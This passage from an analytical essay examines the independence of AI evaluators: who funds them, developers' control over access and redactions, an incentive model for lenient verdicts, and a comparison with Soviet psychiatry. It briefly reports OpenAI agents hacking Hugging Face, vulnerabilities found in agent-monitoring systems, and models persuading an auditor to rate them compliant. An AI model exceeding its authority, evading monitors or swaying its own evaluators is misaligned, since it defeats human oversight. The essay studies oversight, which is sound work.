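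The forensic experiment is the closer parallel for the parts of an AI evaluation that depend on judgement, such as deciding how hard to try to make a model misbehave, which failures count as serious and how to word the conclusion. The PCL-R results suggest that loyalty to a client could affect these decisions without any instruction from the developer and without the evaluator noticing. But the forensic experts each scored files alone for one of two opposing sides, whereas AI evaluators usually work in teams and may not see themselves as on the developer's side. Researchers could test whether AI evaluators show this effect by giving them the same transcripts of a model's behaviour and telling different evaluators that different clients had commissioned the work.

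As a business, credit rating is more like AI evaluation, because a few specialised firms depend on large repeat clients. If the pattern Jiang and colleagues found applies to AI evaluation, bias would be most likely where the contract is valuable or the result is close to a threshold that matters to the developer. The contrary study shows why leniency is hard to prove from verdicts alone, since it relied on comparing ratings with a large number of defaults. An AI model that passes an evaluation and causes no disaster may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it in the way the evaluator missed.

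The emissions study gives a reason to doubt that having more evaluators will make evaluations stricter if developers can choose freely among them. But while a driver gains nothing from learning that an old car pollutes, a developer may want to find a dangerous flaw before its customers do. Such a developer might choose a strict evaluator for private testing before release, but would have less reason to choose one for a verdict it intended to publish.

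## What is known about how AI evaluators are paid and treated

Developers conduct most of the evaluations they report when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that conducted it, then looked for that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per system card.

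Different developers used the same few outside evaluators, some of whom had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The evaluators' funding came mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders and evaluators had been matched at random.

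The study relied only on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may understate how many evaluators take developers' money. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a test that takes weeks, and it leaves out any outside work that the developer did not cite. The 68% therefore describes only the evidence that developers present at release.

Outsiders also publish their own assessments, often on other subjects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) reviewed developers' and outsiders' assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices. They found that coverage of these subjects was uneven, while general capability tests were widespread.

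When funding is concentrated, several evaluators could lose support at once if one funder changed its priorities. Agreement among evaluators with the same funders is also less reassuring than agreement among those with separate funders, although shared funding does not make any single result wrong.

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues name four private evaluators as examples (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Only a few developers take part, all voluntarily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual routes to an outside evaluation. The developer either agrees to let an evaluator in or commissions and pays for the work. In both cases the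 developer largely controls what the evaluator assesses and what the public learns. The paper also cites reports of developers withholding details of models and setting very short deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in better terms, but a short deadline can still weaken a test.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gets most of its funding from donations. Its website lists individual donors, charitable foundations, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

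METR does accept access to models and "significant free tokens" from developers. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use.) METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for the same work or do less of it. METR is therefore less dependent on developers than an evaluator funded by their fees, but not wholly independent.

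METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was not immune to "conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

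Barnes also wrote that the pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. A donation rule does not address this. An evaluator's employee may hope to work for a developer even if the evaluator never takes that developer's money.

Apollo Research, a London organisation best known for testing whether models deceive people, began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, some of them from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. METR turns down developers' money, but some evaluators accept it. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it offered to pay its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Such terms remove the most obvious incentive to report favourable findings, but an evaluator may still want another contract.

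The two government bodies are publicly funded. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Developers have contributed to the Alignment Project, a fund the institute runs, but that money pays for outside research, not the institute's own evaluations.

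Government funding means an evaluator does not need developers' fees, but it does not make the evaluator disinterested, because the same government may want developers to invest in its country or supply its armed forces. Both bodies have also relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

#### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Philanthropic money can also come from people with a stake in a developer. The article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an original source for the 2026 reporting on evaluators' donors, draws on the tax filings of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests methods for keeping AI systems under control. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

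The article presents Redwood as an example of outside expertise that depends on a single stream of donations. The filing is good evidence that Redwood's income is erratic but weaker evidence that a donor withdrew, because a charity may record all of a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it.

Three of the investors Anthropic named when it announced its first large funding round in 2021 have ties to organisations that fund AI evaluators. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led the round, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations as supporters. Dustin Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which is not on METR's list but has funded both Apollo and Redwood. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,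 and took a job at Anthropic in 2025.

Donors who hold shares in Anthropic could gain from reassuring findings about its models. But they have also given money for years because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and alarming findings would support that view. These ties are indirect conflicts of interest for the evaluators, but they are not evidence that any donor changed a finding.

### Anthropic and Accenture

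In September 2026 Anthropic took on the consulting firm Accenture as a paid evaluator. Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. The evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, as Anthropic had pledged earlier that month. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

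Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what independent evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said money from a common pool or from government would be better.

Accenture also had other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Anthropic, 2025). About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on it. Accenture therefore sells services based on the product it will evaluate, and a damaging finding could make those services harder to sell.

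The New York garages that both tested and repaired cars had a similar conflict. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator lacks. But its size does not protect the part of its business that depends on customers trusting Claude.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) included independence among its requirements for evaluators, meaning that they should not own shares in the company they assess or rely on it financially or operationally. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Whether Accenture meets the requirement depends on what counts as dependence. Business with Anthropic is a small part of Accenture's total, but it may matter a great deal to the managers responsible for it.

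So far this is only a conflict of interest. Proving influence would require evidence that the developer changed what an evaluator tested, concluded or published, and Accenture's work was just beginning when Anthropic announced it.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

An older case provides better evidence of influence. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. The first version of the accompanying paper did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

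Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open with them. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

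The contract terms and Besiroglu's admission show that OpenAI influenced what Epoch told the public and when. They do not show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch altered a score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. Differences in testing could explain why this was lower than the original result, since OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, let it use more computing power, and used a different selection of problems. The secrecy itself was harmful, because for six weeks readers had no reason to ask whether a company had seen the questions on which it might later report a score.

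Epoch AI now promises on its funding page to disclose any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. These investments are another possible conflict of interest, but readers can take them into account.

### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports several times without payment, but Anthropic controlled its access to confidential evidence. If this control was enough to compromise METR's independence, its published reviews would likely avoid serious criticism of the company.

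In October 2025, METR (2025) gave a mild early review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might secretly sabotage people's work. METR asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their texts several times. Such revisions may correct errors or soften criticism. METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. It acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

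Later work was more critical. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI taking over AI research. The concern is that AI could speed up its own development too much for people to manage the dangers. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

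#### The assessment of November 2026

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

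*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not move freely through Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try those models, and that its access exceeded its expectations. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions.

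Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks with easily graded results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

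The public could not check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

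Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary, according to Brinsa. This is plausible, since a rival could use details of how a company speeds up its research. But outsiders cannot see whether each deletion was needed, so they have to take this on trust too. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

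Some work of this kind is published without heavy redaction. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents might act against the company using them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could use, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The four companies may have had less to hide on that subject than Anthropic had on the methods behind its research.

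Anthropic also narrowed the November assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. In one respect this matters more than the redactions, because an evaluator has at least seen redacted evidence and can take it into account, whereas nobody outside Anthropic learned what the dropped check would have found.

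METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures document a conflict of interest and an incentive to be lenient. They don't show that either changed a finding, though the experiment on forensic experts gives some reason to take both seriously.

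#### The company's public and private estimates

On the same day, METR published a criticism that Anthropic had more reason to dislike. In its public August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", so the public report had understated the acceleration.

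METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As in the main assessment, METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

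METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is better evidence against capture than its estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The estimate did not clearly harm the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Rapid progress may also impress customers and investors. But the finding that the public report was more reassuring than the private one reflects badly on Anthropic's candour. METR could make it only because Anthropic had shown it both versions.

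METR's agreement that the risk of catastrophe was low is harder to interpret. It may be correct, but it is also the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, and a mildly captured evaluator might criticise the reasoning while accepting the result. A second team with the same access could test this, as back-checks tested the auditors in Gujarat. Readers of the published report cannot, because the redactions removed much of the evidence they would need.

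The record therefore shows that Anthropic influenced the scope of the assessment and what the public could see. It contains no comparable evidence that Anthropic changed METR's conclusions, and METR's criticisms in May and November are evidence against this.

#### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

Some critics think that METR is too weak and too close to Anthropic for its criticisms to matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the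 people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR published its criticism of the August report. That criticism weakens the claim that METR is not meaningfully independent, at least if independence means willingness to publish unwelcome findings. It does not affect the point about authority, because METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power but could not make the company carry it out. Social ties are also hard to assess from outside. They may make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass friends, but they may also help it learn whom to ask and what to look for.

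### METR's work at OpenAI

In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its title calls the investigation "brief" and "independent". METR had no legal power to demand records from OpenAI, and developers supply the access and tokens it uses in such work. METR's funding policy barred it from taking a fee from the company.

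In late July, METR had published a guide to the questions that outside researchers should answer after an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, the access they might need, and how they should share the results. An evaluator investigating an incident, unlike one testing a model before release, cannot recreate everything that happened by running the model again, so it depends on the logs and other records that the developer has kept and agrees to hand over. A developer could therefore limit the findings by choosing which records to keep or share, without asking for any changes to the report.

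METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They were able to publish their finding that the system, as it existed up to 21 July, had vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

### Assessments of a model's welfare

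Developers have also asked outsiders to examine whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. In 2025 Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic before its release, and Anthropic included a summary in the system card. Eleos found that the model's statements about its own consciousness depended heavily on the interviewer's wording, and warned that such statements are weak evidence of what, if anything, a model experiences. In 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an assessment by an outside psychiatrist, who judged the model's personality to be relatively healthy. A developer has a clear conflict of interest in such assessments, because a finding that a model suffers could oblige it to change how it trains or sells the model. A second assessor would have no accepted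 measurement for checking the result, and the model has no say in who examines it. Neither assessment is evidence that Anthropic influenced the outcome, however, and Eleos's warning made its findings less useful as reassurance.

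## How far the Soviet case applies to AI evaluators

No published work appears to compare Soviet forensic psychiatrists with AI evaluators, or to argue against the comparison. Writers on AI evaluation usually take their precedents from business. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* discusses the Enron accounting scandal and pollution audits in Gujarat, and Kalkar and colleagues discuss credit rating agencies. Writers on Soviet psychiatry compare it with abuses by other governments, as in *Political Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union and in China*.

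The two cases are very different morally, but their incentives may be similar. In both, assessors may favour an interested party because they would suffer more for an honest verdict than for a false one. That claim is worth testing, and it could be true even though AI developers have nothing like the KGB's aims or powers.

### When a false verdict pays

Suppose an assessor knows that the accurate verdict would displease the interested party. A false but pleasing verdict is the more profitable choice if

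*rV* + *P* > *qL*

*V* is the value of the future work the interested party could offer, and *r* is how much an adverse verdict would reduce the chance of getting it. *P* is what the assessor would lose through any other punishment for honesty, such as dismissal or prison. On the right-hand side, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the false verdict, and *L* is what the assessor would then lose.

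In an invented example, an evaluator hopes for $2 million of future work from a developer. An adverse report would lower its chance of getting that work by 50 percentage points, so *r* is 0.5. The developer has no other way to punish it, so *P* is zero. Exposure for a false report would cost the evaluator $5 million, and the chance of exposure, *q*, is 10%. An honest report therefore has an expected cost of $1 million and a false one $500,000, so the evaluator is better off financially with the false report. The two costs are equal when *q* is 0.2, and the honest report costs less when *q* is higher.

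Lowering *r* also helps. At *r* = 0.25, the evaluator breaks even with the original 10% chance of exposure. If the verdict has no effect on who gets the next contract, *r* is zero, so the left-hand side is also zero and even a slight risk of exposure makes honesty the better choice. A generous fee then gives the evaluator no reason to lie, as was the case for auditors in Gujarat once the factories no longer chose them.

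*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives a similar condition for credit rating agencies. In its model, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer chooses to publish the rating. The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. Its reputation suffers only if the investment defaults and investors discover that the agency hid bad news. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely in boom times, when defaults are rare and more investors take ratings at face value. They are also more likely for issuers that bring repeat business. An AI evaluator would face similar incentives during a long period of growth without a serious accident.

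In the Soviet political cases, *P* was high and *L* was close to zero. Foreign critics had exposed many false diagnoses, but exposure did the psychiatrists little harm while their employer wanted those diagnoses. Snezhnevsky remained head of his institute for ten years after the World Psychiatric Association condemned the abuse, whereas a psychiatrist who protested in public could be sent to a labour camp.

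For AI evaluators, *P* is normally small, and *V* includes more than fees. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditor AVERI took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. Under such a policy, *V* still includes the value of access to the next model.

*L* depends partly on the law. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft American bill that would lower *L* by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would raise *L* because the insurers assessing the risk would have their own capital at stake.

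*The Influence of Large Clients on Office-Level Auditor Reporting Decisions* (2000) examined the five largest accounting firms and found no sign that local offices reported more favourably on their biggest clients. A big client brings more fees, but a failed audit of one also brings a greater risk of lawsuits and damage to the firm's reputation, so *V* and *L* rise together. The finding predates the collapse of one of the five firms, Arthur Andersen, after the Enron scandal. It is still a good reason not to infer bias from dependence alone, though it may not apply to evaluators who face little legal risk.

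### Sincere error and the choice of assessor

The inequality describes an assessor who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. The threat of exposure does not deter people who think they are right, as many Soviet psychiatrists apparently did.

Accounting research suggests that this can happen without a police state. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressure that most professionals do not notice. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 working auditors five difficult accounting cases, asking some to suppose that the company had hired them and the rest that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The participants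 had good reason to be careful, since they had all recently left Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In two further experiments, members of the public acted as advisers to one side in a business deal. They valued the company publicly and then privately, and earned a small bonus if their private figure was close to that of impartial experts. Their private valuations were biased too, which suggests that the bias was sincere. The bonus in one of these experiments was only $3, so a larger one might have made them more careful. Advisers who openly represent a buyer or seller are also more partisan than an AI evaluator is supposed to be.

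A second opinion corrects a sincere mistake only if the second assessor does not make the same one. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that social ties between AI evaluators and developers' employees could create a "monoculture" of views about risk. The Soviet parallel is imperfect here, because Snezhnevsky's theory made the verdict that the KGB wanted easier to believe, whereas people who worry about catastrophic AI have no obvious bias towards judging a system safe. Their shared views could instead affect which dangers they test for. Kalkar and colleagues complain that evaluation plans concentrate on catastrophes and neglect more common harms.

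The inequality also assumes a fixed assessor, but the interested party may be able to choose one. If five honest evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and their errors are independent, a developer that hires all five in private and publishes only the most favourable report has a 67% chance of getting one that misses the danger (1 − 0.8⁵). This is true even if *r* is zero for all five. The Soviet authorities did something similar when they sent Grigorenko from Tashkent to the Serbsky.

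In Bolton and colleagues' model, issuers' shopping for favorable ratings can make two competing agencies worse for the market than one. Paying agencies in advance removes their reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike.

The inequality also leaves out conscience. Koryagin and Gluzman told the truth when almost every personal incentive favoured silence. A calculation about one assessor and one client also cannot predict how a whole market will respond to a reform. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, warn that formal models become intractable as more kinds of actors influence one another. They simulated a market of AI developers, customers, funders and regulators, and found that keeping test questions secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few.

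### The five means of control

| Means of control | Soviet political cases | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Investigators could seek another commission | Developers decide whom to admit before release |
| Payment | The state employed all psychiatrists | Evaluators live on fees, donations or public money |
| Career | Party and state controlled posts and promotion | Developers can offer jobs and contracts but do not run the profession |
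| Access to evidence | Commissions could examine the prisoner but relied on investigators for the case file | Developers control unreleased models and internal records |
| Publication | Unauthorised disclosure was a crime | Contracts and redactions limit what evaluators publish |

The way evaluators are selected closely resembles the Soviet case, at least for tests before release. Apollo Research (2026) notes that early access is voluntary, so a developer can also avoid an unwelcome verdict by giving no evaluator access. Soviet investigators, by contrast, had to obtain a report from someone if they wanted a prisoner in a special hospital.

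AI developers may control access more tightly than the Soviet authorities did. A Soviet commission could observe the prisoner in hospital for weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A dissident's friends could also ask a sympathetic psychiatrist to examine him before his arrest, without equipment or official permission, whereas an outside evaluator needs both equipment and the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

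In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, money and model access needed to run it. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the result depends on the researchers' own classification of the projects. But the distinction is useful for an organisation such as METR, which controls its methods and conclusions but uses free tokens from developers. Adan and colleagues would count those tokens as only partly under METR's control, because the developers can withdraw them.

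The Soviet comparison is much weaker for pay and careers. An AI evaluator can refuse fees, find other donors or move to a university, while a Soviet psychiatrist had no employer but the state. AI companies also have less control over what evaluators publish than the Soviet state had over its psychiatrists. METR could at least report that Anthropic had redacted its evidence.

### Prison, false reassurance and monopoly

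The biggest difference is what can happen to an assessor who speaks out. Soviet courts sent Gluzman and Koryagin to labour camps. An AI evaluator may lose a contract or access to models, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk legal threats, but these dangers are much less severe. AI evaluators can therefore refuse to comply much more easily, so Soviet rates of compliance can't be used to estimate theirs.

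Most Soviet psychiatrists who complied were not personally threatened with prison, and some gave in to ordinary pressures, such as a telephone call from a party office or a senior institute's diagnosis. Similar pressures exist in AI evaluation. But everyone in Soviet psychiatry knew what had happened to Gluzman, and there is no way to tell how effective a friendly request would have been without his example. Auditors and forensic experts faced no such threat, so evidence from them is more informative on that question.

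The errors also run in opposite directions. A Soviet psychiatrist who made a false diagnosis had to describe symptoms of an illness that did not exist and sign the description. An AI evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe has missed a real danger, and could do so by ending the search early. Every sentence in the resulting report might still be true, so undue leniency is easier to commit and harder to prove than a false diagnosis.

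The two cases also differ in who will complain. A dissident knew that he was sane, and so did his family and friends, who smuggled out the evidence. A developer has little reason to protest against a mistaken finding that its model is safe, and the people the model might harm do not know they are at risk. However, outsiders can test a model as often as they like after its release, whereas foreign doctors waited years to examine a Soviet patient. For dangers that outsiders can test for, the chance of exposing a mistaken finding could therefore be low before release and higher afterwards.

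In the Soviet case, the false diagnosis was a means of punishing the person assessed. Each one that a court accepted took away that person's freedom, and according to van Voren, Koryagin noticed that detention tended to last about as long as the prison sentence for the same charge. A false "safe" rating usually benefits the assessed company, and it may harm nobody if no one misuses the model and the missed fault never matters. If the fault does matter, the harm could fall on many people who had no part in the assessment. A psychiatrist who gives a false diagnosis also betrays a doctor's duty to the patient, and an evaluator has no equivalent duty to a developer. Because of these differences, "victim" and "abuse" are the wrong words for an ordinary lenient evaluation.

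AI evaluation has no monopoly like the one held by Snezhnevsky's school or the Soviet state. Several evaluators work for or with several developers, and journalists and campaigners can publish criticism without permission. The Future of Life Institute, for example, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth". In terms of the inequality, rival evaluators and a free press raise the chance of exposure, and an evaluator that loses one client may keep the others. This protection is limited because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the press can report only what gets out of the companies. Having several evaluators also lets developers shop for a favourable report if they can hide unfavourable ones.

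Soviet prisoners had almost no influence on their diagnosis, but an AI model may be able to persuade its assessor to judge it favourably. Strange Loop Canon describes a simulation in which models explained their conduct to an auditor, whose final report changed to "compliant" in one case in eight. Even an evaluator free of pressure from the developer could therefore reach a false verdict because the model persuaded it.

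### When the state is the interested party

The Soviet case is a warning against relying only on government evaluations of AI models to avoid developers' influence over evaluators, because in the Soviet Union the interested party was the state. Van Voren writes that the oath Soviet doctors swore from 1971 made them answerable above all to the Communist Party.

The same inequality applies to a government evaluator, with *V* as a budget or a career and *r* as the damage that an unwelcome finding would do to it. The direction of the bias depends on what the government wants. A government that fears an accident may want strict tests, while one with a commercial or military interest in the developer may want reassurance. A government in dispute with a developer might welcome a finding that the developer's model is dangerous. This would be closer to the Soviet pattern than anything a developer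 could do, because the state would be using an adverse verdict against the party it had assessed. No government body that now tests AI is known to have done this.

There are still good arguments for government evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an American proposal for compulsory testing before release. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. But under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. A government that disliked strict testing could therefore weaken it without altering any reports, by leaving CAISI short of staff.

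Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) likewise complains that companies don't have to act on evaluators' advice. This also gives AI developers less reason to influence evaluators than they would have if the findings could stop a release. The Serbsky's reports, by contrast, mattered to the KGB because courts almost always accepted them.

Government evaluators may also depend on others for expertise and equipment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that regulators can require evaluations but seldom know enough about each subject to design them. The problem is real, although the paper is promoting its own method as the solution. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by ten government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute at first labelled data and later designed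 tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. It may have been able to, but being a government body did not give it control of the test.

Defenders of government evaluation can reply with good reason that most countries now testing AI have the independent courts, legislatures and newspapers that the Soviet Union lacked. The American delegation of 1989 worked for a government with a stake in its findings, but its report appeared and contradicted some of that government's allegations. By contrast, the Soviet leadership could shelve the party's own inquiry into psychiatric abuse in the 1950s because no court, parliament or newspaper could demand the report.

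These institutions can correct an evaluator only if they can see the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's state auditor tried to examine an algorithm used by the state's unemployment agency. The agency relied on a private developer for the data and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records. The auditor was free to criticise another part of government but lacked the records to do so properly. When an evaluator tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the government may also have sound reasons to keep the results secret, which makes it hard for a court or newspaper to tell whether the verdict is right. There is little direct evidence so far on how well outside institutions check government evaluators of AI.

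Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body supervising private evaluators should not conduct evaluations itself and may need protection from political shifts and funding restrictions. An official who wanted a particular verdict would then have to influence more than one organisation. Soviet political cases also passed through several organisations, but the Communist Party had power over all of them.

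## Rules on who pays and who chooses the evaluator

A developer that hires its own evaluator controls both the choice of evaluator and the evaluator's income. With a *pooled fund*, it would control neither, because all the assessed companies would pay into the fund and an administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment used a similar arrangement and false reports fell sharply, but the researchers had raised the money themselves. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a permanent, compulsory fund could work for AI. The American laws passed so far mostly let the developer choose and pay its evaluator.

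### How a pooled fund would work

The evaluators in this plan are *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. One body would decide which organisations qualify. A fund administrator within that body, but governed separately, would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Developers and evaluators would have no part in governing the fund administrator. A publicly accountable authority would approve its budget and fees, and auditors would publish an annual audit of its accounts.

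The law would require companies to pay in advance. Each company's fee would depend on how much work its models would probably need, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with American drug regulation, where companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their clinical trials. They argue that a company that creates a risk usually knows the most about it but may still spend too little on studying or reducing it.

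*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a voluntary fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and a nonprofit would run it. Companies could set this up without a law, but a company that disliked a finding could stop contributing.

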